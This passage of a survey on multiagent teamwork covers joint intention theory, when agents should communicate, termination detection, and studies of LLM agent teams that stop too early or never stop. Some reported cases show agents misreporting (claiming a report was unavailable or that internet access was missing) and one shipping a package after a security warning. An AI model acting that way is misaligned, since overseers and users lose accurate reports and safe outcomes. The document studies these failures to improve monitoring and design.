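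The results were less clear in Transport, the troop-carrying mission. The reckless team managed with one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team, which suggests that the balanced team was still sending more than it needed to. But when Tambe had the transports arrive late at the meeting point, only the reckless team went wrong. The experiment shows that selective communication can eliminate most messages without ruining the mission, but not how close the balanced team came to the best possible choice, because Tambe had not calculated what that was.

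### Teamwork as a decision problem

In *Multiagent Teamwork*, a 2002 conference paper, Pynadath and Tambe set out to calculate when telling teammates is worth the cost. They treat mutual belief and joint commitment only as means to better team performance. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* is the longer version of the same study.

In their model, a team is a group of agents that all want the same thing. The model specifies the possible states of the world, what each agent can do and observe, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and which messages the agents can send. A single reward function, the same for every agent, gives the value of each state and action and subtracts the cost of messages. Time passes in steps:

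1. Each agent makes an observation and updates its beliefs.
2. Each agent chooses a message, or stays silent.
3. The agents update their beliefs again in the light of the messages.
4. Each agent acts, the team receives its reward, and the world changes.

A policy specifies what each agent says and does given everything it has seen and heard so far. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Messages arrive instantly and without error, and the agents have common knowledge of the whole model, so a single message immediately creates mutual belief, without the difficulties of unreliable channels.

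Pynadath and Tambe first ask how hard it is to find the best policy. The answer depends on what the agents can observe and on whether messages cost anything:

| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent can see the whole state of the world | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
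| Even their observations together may leave doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody can observe anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

These labels rank problems by difficulty. A computer can solve a P-complete problem in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size. NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder, and NEXP-complete problems are provably harder. For them, the time needed can grow exponentially or faster.

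In the general case, where a team has at least two agents and messages may cost something, finding the best policy is NEXP-complete (Theorem 1). The proof builds on other researchers' earlier result that planning is NEXP-complete for a team without messages, which is a special case of the model.

By Theorem 2, if messages are free, agents can do no better than to tell each other everything they observe. Agents who share all their observations can work out what each of them would have said and done under any other policy, even one with silences or lies, and do the same, so they can earn at least as much reward. The team then faces the same problem as a single agent that has all their sensors and can take all their actions. Free messages therefore reduce the problem's complexity to PSPACE-complete when the agents' combined observations may leave the state of the world uncertain (Theorem 3),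 and to P-complete when they don't (Theorem 4).

If every agent can see the whole state, or none of them can see anything, messages add no information, so the penalty for sending them doesn't affect how hard it is to find the best policy (Theorems 5 and 6). Switching off all the sensors makes that policy easier to find, but the team will probably perform much worse.

### What the best announcement takes into account

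Theorem 7 applies when one agent first knows that the team has achieved its goal. The agent should announce this if doing so now, rather than never, raises the team's expected reward by at least the cost of the message. This policy is *locally* optimal, because it considers only one announcement at one moment.

Tambe's rule in STEAM has the same structure as the exact calculation in Theorem 7, so the theorem supports the rule's form, but STEAM simplifies the calculation. It uses one probability for everything the teammates might believe and one cost for everything that might go wrong. The exact calculation considers every possible history that could have led to the present situation and every possible future, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas STEAM's comparison takes constant time.

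### The escort and the transport

To measure what the simpler rules lose, Pynadath and Tambe modelled two helicopters, Escort and Transport, flying across enemy territory. A radar stands at one of eight equally likely places along the route, and only Escort can destroy it. The enemy will destroy Transport if it flies at its normal height while the radar is working, so Transport flies very low, at half speed, until it sees that the radar is gone or Escort tells it so. The team earns a reward for every step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so it earns more if Transport arrives sooner.

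Escort and Transport are jointly committed to destroying the radar, and Escort must decide whether to announce that it has done so. Pynadath and Tambe varied *observability* and the cost of the message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. Observability determines how likely Transport is to see the destruction for itself, from impossible at 0 to certain at 1.

They then compared four ways of deciding with the locally optimal policy. Agents in Jennings's style always announce the news as soon as they know it. Silent agents never do. STEAM agents use Tambe's rule, with the cost of miscoordination set to either low or medium. The table gives the reward that each loses compared with the locally optimal policy:

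| Policy | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Stay silent | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always telling does worst when messages have a high cost and Transport can see well. If a message costs 1 and Transport is certain to see the explosion, the message adds nothing and the team loses 1. Silence does worst when messages have a low cost and Transport sees badly. The near-tie between their averages depends on the range of costs that Pynadath and Tambe chose, so it is weak evidence about teams in general. If no message had cost more than 0.5, always telling would have looked better.

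The result qualifies Jennings's own experiments, in which agents that reported problems wasted the least effort. Here too, telling teammates works better than staying silent across a broad range of conditions, but not when sending messages is burdensome and the partner would probably find out anyway.

STEAM does better than either fixed policy on average. Most of its remaining losses arise because, for any one combination of observability and message cost, a STEAM agent either always announces the radar's destruction or never does. The locally optimal Escort also considers where Transport is. If Transport still has most of its route ahead, announcing the destruction is worthwhile even when message cost is high, because Transport can then fly fast for longer. With the medium setting, STEAM agents sent too many messages when observability was low and message cost was high. Tambe had noticed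 excessive messages in a similar mission in 1997 and treated them as an exception. The later analysis shows that they were typical of such conditions.

In this small example, a computer could find the locally optimal policy in under five seconds, so there was no reason to accept STEAM's losses. With more agents and longer missions, the exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

### Waiting to see whether the partner knows

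Pynadath and Tambe also searched for the *globally* optimal policy, which lets Escort speak at any time, not just when it first has news. The search always took more than 150 minutes. The resulting policy was on average only 0.011 better than the locally optimal one, and at most 0.120 better, but the search revealed an option that STEAM's decision tree lacks.

When observability is high, Escort does best to destroy the radar and then wait one step before deciding whether to tell Transport. Escort can see from Transport's position whether it has sped up. If it has, Transport must already know that the radar is gone, and Escort doesn't need to send a message. If Transport is still flying slowly, Escort sends one. The search found this strategy by comparing policies, without anyone programming it into the model.

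An agent can decide whether to speak at once or wait by comparing expected costs. Suppose a message costs c, leaving the partner uninformed for one more step costs d, and the probability that the partner doesn't know is τ. Speaking at once costs c. Waiting costs nothing if the partner already knows and c + d if not, so its expected cost is τ(c + d). With invented values of c = 4 and d = 2, waiting has an expected cost of 1.2 if τ is 20% and 4.8 if τ is 80%, so it is better to wait in the first case and speak at once in the second. Waiting also requires the agent to be able to tell from its partner's behaviour what the partner knows. Escort can see Transport's speed, but a searcher on one side of a mountain cannot see whether a teammate on the other side has stopped looking.

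### Whether this refutes joint intention theory

Pynadath and Tambe conclude that attaining mutual belief is suboptimal in many settings. Unless Transport is certain to see the radar's destruction, the helicopters cannot be sure of mutual belief without a message. Yet in many of the combinations, the locally optimal Escort sometimes does not send one. In those cases, the team does better without mutual belief than it would by sending a message to attain it.

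Tambe had already argued in defence that joint intention theory commits agents to attaining mutual belief but does not require them to communicate. An agent may look for the most efficient way to fulfil the commitment, and STEAM's rule is an attempt to find it.

This defence works well for the policy of waiting. It is common knowledge that the helicopters can see each other's position, so when Transport speeds up, they form a mutual belief that the radar has been destroyed, without any message. If Transport doesn't speed up, Escort sends a message, which establishes the same mutual belief. Escort keeps its commitment in both cases and sends a message only when one is needed.

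The defence that silence is an efficient way to reach mutual belief fails when Escort decides never to speak and Transport moves slowly all the way to the end. In that case, the two may never reach mutual belief, and an agent may not drop a persistent goal merely because pursuing it is burdensome.

The duty to inform would need a condition, so that a member who learns that the task is over has to want the others to know only if telling them is worthwhile. Putting this condition in the reason clause instead, so that the joint commitment depends on it, would still require a message. If Escort privately decided that telling the others wasn't worthwhile, it would have learned that the reason no longer holds, and under Smith and Cohen's version it would have to make that mutually believed before it could drop the task.

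The definition also sets no deadline for reaching mutual belief. If Escort expects to mention the radar after both helicopters have landed, it still has the goal that they *eventually* mutually believe the radar is gone. Escort therefore satisfies the definition, even though Transport has flown slowly all the way. This is another way to avoid the contradiction, but it works only because the theory requires so little about when teammates speak.

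The results show that a designer who wants the best performance should not follow joint intention theory to the letter when sending messages has serious drawbacks. They do not refute the theory as an account of what commitment is, because it never claimed that keeping a commitment always benefits the team. They also weaken the theory less than it may seem. Driver B followed A through a moment of doubt mainly because A would save him from wasting his time. If A weighs B's losses as the team's own, A will stay silent only when B has little to lose, so B can still rely on A when it matters. However, B's trust now depends on A's estimate of those losses as well as A's good faith.

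The comparison also leaves out much of the purpose of commitments. In the decision model, the agents settle their policies in advance, never change their minds and have identical interests, so none of them needs assurance that a partner will persist. A simple duty to report is more useful to agents that cannot calculate an optimal policy or that keep revising their plans.

### Deciding when to speak without an exact calculation

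Planning remains hard when messages carry a penalty. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) still describes multiagent planning as NEXP-complete in general, and as equivalent to planning for a single agent if communication is perfect and carries no penalty. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a model with penalties for messages is equivalent to one in which agents sometimes cannot communicate at all. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) proves that learning when to communicate is NP-hard even for two agents over three time steps. Most researchers therefore look for good approximations.

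One simple approach is to fix when agents share information. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2005) had agents route telephone calls through a simulated network and tell each other about their spare capacity only after they finished with a call. Compared with established methods, this connected up to 60% more calls and needed as little as a quarter of the messages. They also tried having every agent broadcast every change. As with Tambe's cautious team, this was too much for the computer, which ran out of memory on the smallest network.

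Agents can also learn when to speak by trial and error. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, compared several systems on a task in which predators that see only neighbouring squares search a grid for prey. In IC3Net, each agent learns a "gate" that opens or closes its channel at each step, while in CommNet the agents always share. Kaman replaced the learned gate with a fixed rule: two agents communicate only when their beliefs differ by more than a set amount.

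On a small grid, IC3Net succeeded 89% of the time, slightly more than Kaman's rule at any setting. CommNet succeeded 18% of the time, and agents that could not communicate always failed. On a larger grid, Kaman's rule succeeded 42% of the time at its best setting, against 31% for IC3Net, while CommNet and the silent agents always failed. That advantage is uncertain, because Kaman ran each version only five times and the results varied from run to run. CommNet also rewards its agents differently, so its failure may not be due to too much communication. The rule also has a practical problem, because each agent needs to know what the other believed a moment ago to find out whether their beliefs differ, and that is the information a message would provide.

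*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to STEAM. Its simulated drones search a disaster area for survivors. Before reporting a finding, a drone weighs how much it would help the team against the resources needed to send it over a weak radio link. The drone stays silent if the benefit is smaller, and it uses a more robust signal for more valuable messages. A coordinator regularly broadcasts what the team knows, so each drone can tell which of its findings would be new. The drones met the same targets as teams that reported at carefully chosen regular intervals, while reducing use of the radio channel by a factor of 1.2 to 8.5.

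This study also bears on whether "low, medium and high" are good enough. Rezazadeh and colleagues found that the drones kept most of their advantage even when their estimates of a message's value were typically wrong by a factor of seven. An error changes the decision only when the message's value is close to the threshold for sending it, and then sending and staying silent work out about equally well. But in the search task, the advantage disappeared when the estimates ignored the message's content. STEAM's losses fit this pattern. Its rough numbers do little harm in themselves, but it does worse when it gives a message the same value whether Transport is near its destination or far from it.

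Other recent systems estimate what each teammate needs. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) chooses what to send to each receiver within a fixed budget, without changing the agents' rules for acting. The robots in *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) model what each recipient may know, and lose reward for every message and every request for clarification. Their model stops at this first level and leaves out what the recipient thinks the robot knows. The first level is enough to decide whether a message would be news to the recipient, although mutual belief requires infinitely many levels.

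### Agents that talk too much

Teams of language-model agents usually communicate in ordinary language, and their designers often treat these messages as part of the agents' reasoning. *Communication to Completion* (2025) points out that the main frameworks for building such teams rarely account for drawbacks such as delays or the effort of switching between tasks.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, put a price on talking. Their agents do household tasks together, such as finding and carrying objects in a building where each sees only part of the rooms. A message takes up time that the agent could have spent moving, and arrives one step later. A language model lists what the agent is unsure about, such as whether the food is in the living room, and proposes an action for each possibility. It then scores each action:

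score = (how likely the possibility is × how much the action would help) − the cost of the action

An agent uses the same scale to compare sending a message with walking to the next room. The message can also be a question, such as whether its partner has seen the food, which extends Tambe's rule from reporting information to asking for it.

In one set of tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the language model, two of these agents finished in 43 steps on average and sent 1.7 messages. Teams from four earlier systems took 47 to 64 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. The agents also did best with two other small models. But the systems differ in how they plan as well as in how much they talk, so sending fewer messages explains only part of the result. When Seo and colleagues removed the part that organises the possibilities, the agents sent even fewer messages, 0.26 on average, but took longer, at 47 steps.

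They also had 12 people work with the agent. The participants preferred it to an agent that spoke before every physical action, which disrupted their work, and to one that never spoke, which left them unable to follow its intentions. The study is small, but it suggests that human partners dislike both extremes that Tambe tested on pilots.

It is less clear that more communication helps capable agents by default. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gives agents a shared channel without assigning them roles or telling them to use it. It cites one study in which agents told to share their findings outperformed independent agents. It also cites CooperBench, in which agents had to coordinate code changes and communication did not reliably help.

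One reason may be that these agents have to decide what to say as well as whether to speak. Escort's message had only one possible content, and Transport knew what to do with it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives a harder example. One agent knows which connector a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that they match. If the agents exchange only these estimates, they learn nothing, however easy the messages are to send. They need to tell each other the type of connector. The study separates three possible failures: the message format may leave out what the team needs, the sender may fail to pick out the relevant evidence, or the receiver may fail to use it. STEAM's rule addresses none of these, because it assumes that a teammate who receives the news will understand it and act on it.

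## Detecting that shared work is finished

The duty to inform applies to a member who comes to believe that the task is over. In the examples so far, that belief usually came from a single event, such as the destruction of a radar or a phone call from the walker's sister. When several agents divide up a task and keep passing parts of it to each other, there may be no such event, and each agent sees only its own part.

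### Three things that "finished" can mean

Suppose volunteers are searching a mountain for a lost walker, helped by a drone that flies a programmed pattern. "The search is finished" could mean that no work is left: nobody is searching, and no request is on its way that would start someone searching again. It could mean that the team has met its goal, because the walker is safe. Or it could mean that the team mutually believes he is safe. Each of these can be true when the other two are false:

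| Situation | No work left? | Goal met? | Team believes goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone has searched their own area without success and gone to bed** | Yes | No | No |
| **The walker has taken a bus home, and the team is still searching** | No | Yes | No |
| **The volunteers mistake another man for the walker and go home, but nobody recalls the drone** | No | No | Yes |

In joint intention theory, a successful commitment ends when the team believes it has met its goal. A computer system can usually detect only that no work is left, while the walker's family wants to know whether he is safe. Teams make mistakes when they treat one of these conditions as proof of another. For example, an empty task list shows that the goal has been met only if the list contained the right tasks and the agents did them properly.

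### When every process looks idle

In distributed computing, termination detection means finding out that no work is left. Each process, or running program, is either active or idle. An active process can send messages and can become idle at any time. An idle process does nothing until it receives a message, which makes it active again. The computation has terminated when every process is idle and no message is in transit, a state known as quiescence.

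Asking each process in turn whether it is idle can't establish that the shared work is finished. Suppose A asks B, which replies that it is idle. C then sends B more work and becomes idle, so when A asks C, it gives the same reply. Both replies were true, but B will start work again when C's message arrives. Asking a second time may not help, because if the message is slow, B and C will both still be idle.

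Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980, in which every message that carries work eventually gets an acknowledgement:

1. The process that starts the computation is the root.
2. A process joins the computation when it receives work. The sender becomes its parent, and the process does not acknowledge this message yet.
3. A process that has already joined acknowledges any further message immediately.
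4. When a process is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent, it acknowledges its parent's message and leaves the computation.
5. When the root is idle and has received all its acknowledgements, the computation has terminated.

Suppose A, B and C are searching a company's documents for a missing contract. A starts the job and shares it between B and C. C finishes quickly, but B passes some of its documents on to C:

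| What happens | Acknowledgements A is waiting for | Acknowledgements B is waiting for | C's parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends work to B and C, then becomes idle | 2 | 0 | None |
| Both messages arrive | 2 | 0 | A |
| B sends some documents to C, finishes the rest and becomes idle | 2 | 1 | A |
| C finishes its first batch and acknowledges A's message | 1 | 1 | None |
| B's message reaches C | 1 | 1 | B |
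| C finishes the second batch and acknowledges B's message | 1 | 0 | None |
| B acknowledges A's message | 0 | 0 | None |

After the fourth line, all three processes are idle, but B's message is still on its way to C. A is waiting for B's acknowledgement, so it does not conclude that the search is over. B cannot send the acknowledgement until C has processed the extra documents.

The same reasoning works for any number of processes. An active process has not yet acknowledged its parent's message, so its parent cannot leave. The parent therefore has not acknowledged its own parent's message, and so on up to the root. If a message is in transit, its sender is still waiting for an acknowledgement and cannot leave either. So while any work remains, the root is either active or waiting. This method requires one acknowledgement for every message that carries work, which doubles the number of messages.

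At the end, A knows that no work is left, but B and C do not. C cannot distinguish finishing the second batch from finishing the first, when more work was on its way. A can tell the others that the search is over, but if messages can get lost, this announcement cannot give them common knowledge of it. A also doesn't know whether the search was done well, because C would have sent its acknowledgements even if it had looked in the wrong folder.

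The algorithm assumes that messages arrive and processes keep running. If C crashes before acknowledging B's message, A will wait forever, like the helicopter company whose scout had crashed. After a failure, the algorithm may never report termination, but it never reports it too early.

### How language-model agents accept and end tasks

Teams of language-model agents usually have no explicit joint commitment, but they still need ways to hand over tasks and to stop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) names two emerging standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents access to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different organisations give each other tasks.

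A2A marks an open task as submitted, in progress or waiting for more input, and a finished one as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A rejection corresponds to a refusal in Smith and Cohen's protocol. Completed, failed and cancelled roughly correspond to a task being achieved, impossible or irrelevant. But "completed" means only that the agent doing the work considers it done. The agent that asked for the work may not have checked or accepted the result, and a third agent that depends on the result may not hear about it.

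A task state covers one request, so the designer still has to decide who can end the whole team's work. Often it is a supervisor. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) gave agents four tools: one to list the other agents, one to send a message, one to wait for messages, and one to submit the final result and close the interaction. Only the lead agent could use the last tool, and it did not need the others' agreement.

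Other systems let any agent declare the work complete. The agents in *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) have no fixed roles, and any of them can submit the team's final answer. Their instructions are to submit when the solution is "complete or good enough" and to finish in the shortest time possible, which may encourage them to stop early.

Agents that debate a question often stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not they have settled it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such debate in which a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree.

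### Stopping too late or too early

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures of seven systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Most of these systems ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the October 2025 version, 12.4% of the failures involved agents that did not recognise the conditions for stopping, and so might carry on unnecessarily. Another 6.2% involved agents that stopped before they had exchanged the information they needed or met their goal.

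Failing to recognise the end was therefore twice as common as stopping too early, but not necessarily twice as harmful. Agents that keep talking after they have finished waste time and money, while agents that stop early may deliver a program that doesn't work. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often end without a clear error signal, so the user may not notice at first.

It is also hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced failures, including agents stopping too early, into successful runs and tested how well language models could diagnose them. The best model they tried, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time on its own. Their method, which first turns the record of a run into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, was right 28% to 54% of the time. These figures cover all the kinds of failure tested, so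 they do not show how hard it is to diagnose early stopping in particular.

Sometimes the mistake is in ordinary program code, not in the agent's judgement. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop because a programmer wrote the stopping condition incorrectly.

### Finding unfinished work in the pattern of messages

Yang and colleagues tried to catch such failures while the agents were still working. In their March 2026 study, a monitoring program records who sends what to whom, and what each agent does with the messages it receives. It uses this record to build a graph of the team's work. It holds back each new message until it has checked the graph for problems, including four that concern how work ends or gets lost:

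| Failure | What the program detects | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| **Early termination** | An agent submits the final answer while some work is unresolved | Returns the answer to that agent with details of the unresolved work |
| **Missing termination** | No work remains, but nobody submits an answer | Adds a note to a message that no work remains |
| **Orphaned event** | A message has had no recipient for too long | Returns it to the sender with an explanation |
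| **Deadlock** | Work remains, but no agent has become active for too long | Sends a new message to all the agents |

The agents worked on two artificial tasks, which they had to split up, process and merge. Some teams had to process twice as much as their members could handle at once. Yang and colleagues measured error by adding the share of work that a team left out to the share it repeated unnecessarily. For example, six agents with different capacities and too much work averaged an error of 0.85 without the monitoring program and 0.57 with it.

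Average error fell in nine of the ten settings, but the drop was statistically significant in only three, all with twice as much work as the team could handle at once. Teams with the program took longer in eight settings, partly because they kept working when teams without it submitted incomplete answers. Each setting had only ten runs. Yang and colleagues do not name the language model they used, so it is unclear how much a more capable model would benefit.

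They also ran a team of twenty agents, which produced no answer within 120 seconds without the program but produced a valid one in under 70 seconds with it. Before the team answered, the program had detected four early terminations, one missing termination and one orphaned event, among other problems. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that a large team can both stop work too early and fail to stop when it should during the same task.

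The graph, like Dijkstra and Scholten's acknowledgements, keeps track of work that is still on its way to an agent. The program can also act when an agent stops responding, whereas the algorithm would keep waiting. But a single program needs access to every message, which may be impossible when the agents belong to different organisations.

The program also cannot check whether an answer is good. In these tasks, a software tool marked each piece of work as processed if the agent had enough capacity and had completed any earlier stages. An agent could leave a piece out or repeat it, but could not process it badly, so the team met its goal by doing all the work once. On a real task, agents could deal with every message and still give the wrong answer.

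### Agreeing on an answer too soon

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) studies teams that stop disagreeing before they have found the right answer. The agents debated medical, financial, ethical and other questions, and saw each other's answers after each round. The models, all open-weight, were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 14B, Gemma 12B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

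Pitre and colleagues collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. They compared such failures with 500 successful debates and adjusted for differences in the mix of questions:

| Problem in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning error** | 35% | 35% |
| **Premature consensus** | 20% | 71% |
| **Failure to recover from or correct a mistake** | 37% | 94% |
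| **Wrong understanding of the question that persisted** | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. The failed debates differed in that the agents agreed too early or did not correct their mistakes. After agreeing too early, agents were more likely than usual to ignore a later correction.

This comparison probably overstates the difference. A language model labelled the problems without being given the correct answer or the result, but it may sometimes have inferred whether the final answer was right. It would then be more likely to label agreement on a wrong answer "premature". A misunderstanding that persists to the end also makes a wrong answer likely almost by definition.

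About 61% of debates began with most agents giving a wrong answer, and only a third of those ended with the right one. When most agents began with the right answer, the team ended with a wrong one about one time in eleven. Debate therefore corrected more answers than it spoiled, but mostly it preserved the majority's initial opinion. A correct minority changed the outcome in 6% of debates and failed to do so in 14%.

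Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did giving agents explicit roles or a hierarchy. Letting agents look up documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

### What newer models do

The study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, also from October 2026, covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models and more practical work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6, and did tasks such as preparing legal documents, updating customer records and negotiating contracts. Each agent had its own private files and acted for its own person or organisation. Some of these people and organisations had opposing interests, so not every group of agents was a team in the sense of joint intention theory.

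Lead agents often submitted the final result before everyone they had contacted had replied. This was more common in larger teams, where more requests were outstanding at any time. In one legal task, a lead asked two specialists for help with a memo about market shares. The lead waited for messages four times, then wrote and submitted the memo. The specialist who held the main expert report had been waiting for another specialist, and finished its assessment only after the interaction had closed. It saved the assessment in its own folder, where the lead could not read it. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, because the score depended only on the final document.

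Another lead on the same task contacted nobody. It wrote that the expert report was "not provided", although it could have got the report by asking a specialist.

In other runs, the agents failed to stop. Some leads kept asking for information after the others had said it was unavailable, and in some groups the agents kept asking each other questions and never submitted anything. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that current systems cannot distinguish a request that someone is still working on from a deadlock.

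A team can also give up on a task it could have done. In one run, the agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of them could reach the internet. When its built-in tool for fetching web pages failed, that agent told the agent in charge that it had no access. It never tried sending a request from the command line, which worked for another agent in a similar run, and the team scored zero.

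Shekkizhar and colleagues do not offer reliable rates for these failures, because each model ran in different software and they chose tasks to expose problems. But their examples show that newer models still make both kinds of mistake about when to stop.

### Which failures a duty to inform would prevent

A duty to inform helps when one agent knows something about the outcome that the others do not. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a coordinator that asked a legal specialist whether a discount was allowed, received an answer, and never passed it on to the agent responsible for updating the customer's record. If the coordinator and that agent had been jointly committed to settling the legal question, the coordinator would have had to share the answer.

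The duty to report that a task is over is much less useful for agents that don't recognise the conditions for stopping, the larger of the two groups in Cemri and colleagues' study. An agent that hasn't realised the task is over has nothing to report. Agents also have nothing to report in a deadlock, where each is waiting for another. These teams need something that detects the end of the task or a lack of progress, such as Yang and colleagues' monitoring program.

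Read strictly, the duty might have prevented the early submission of the legal memo. In joint intention theory, the lead remains committed until the whole team believes that the task is over. The specialist with the unsent assessment would not have believed this, and could have objected. A looser reading, which requires the lead only to announce that the memo is done, might not have helped, because the lead could have made the announcement while closing the interaction.

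Two agents negotiating a cloud computing contract did something close to the closing confirmation that Smith and Cohen require. The buyer's agent wrote out the terms it was about to file and asked the seller's agent to object if its own copy differed. The seller's agent confirmed the terms, the two filings matched, and the run got full marks.

Counting outstanding requests, as Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm does, would also have prevented the early memo, and the lead would not have had to reason about anyone's beliefs. The lead could not have finished until both specialists it had asked had replied. However, a specialist that never replied would hold up the memo forever, so a practical system would need a time limit, after which the lead could submit the memo with a note of what was missing.

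Telling the others can also expose a mistake. If the lead that contacted nobody had first told its colleagues that it could not find the expert report, the specialist who held it could have sent it. But this works only if another agent knows that the belief is wrong and says so. In the World Cup task, the agent with internet access sincerely reported that it had none. If the duty to inform had spread this false belief to all the agents, they would have mutually believed that the task was impossible, and under joint intention theory they would no longer have been committed to it.

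Premature consensus is a similar problem. The agents mutually believe that they have the right answer, so under the theory a joint commitment to finding it has ended properly. If one agent still disagreed, the team would not yet have a mutual belief, and the commitment would continue. But in many of the failed debates, agents that began with the right answer gave it up.

Another message may not help when agents ignore a correction they have already received. In one software task, a security agent warned that a package was malicious and should not be released, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The security agent had fulfilled its duty to inform, but it would have needed the power to block the release in order to prevent it.

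Many of these failures are therefore mistakes about whether the team has met its goal, and a separate check on the result addresses them more directly. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. Clearer roles, including a rule about who had the final say, increased its success rate by 9.4%, while checking the program against the original goal increased it by 15.6%. The comparison covers only one system, but it suggests that testing whether the work is finished is more useful than deciding who may declare it finished.

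Designers cannot count on agents to check each other's claims against the facts. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Such checks happened only when the system enforced them, for example by automatically comparing two sets of results and rejecting them if they differed too much.
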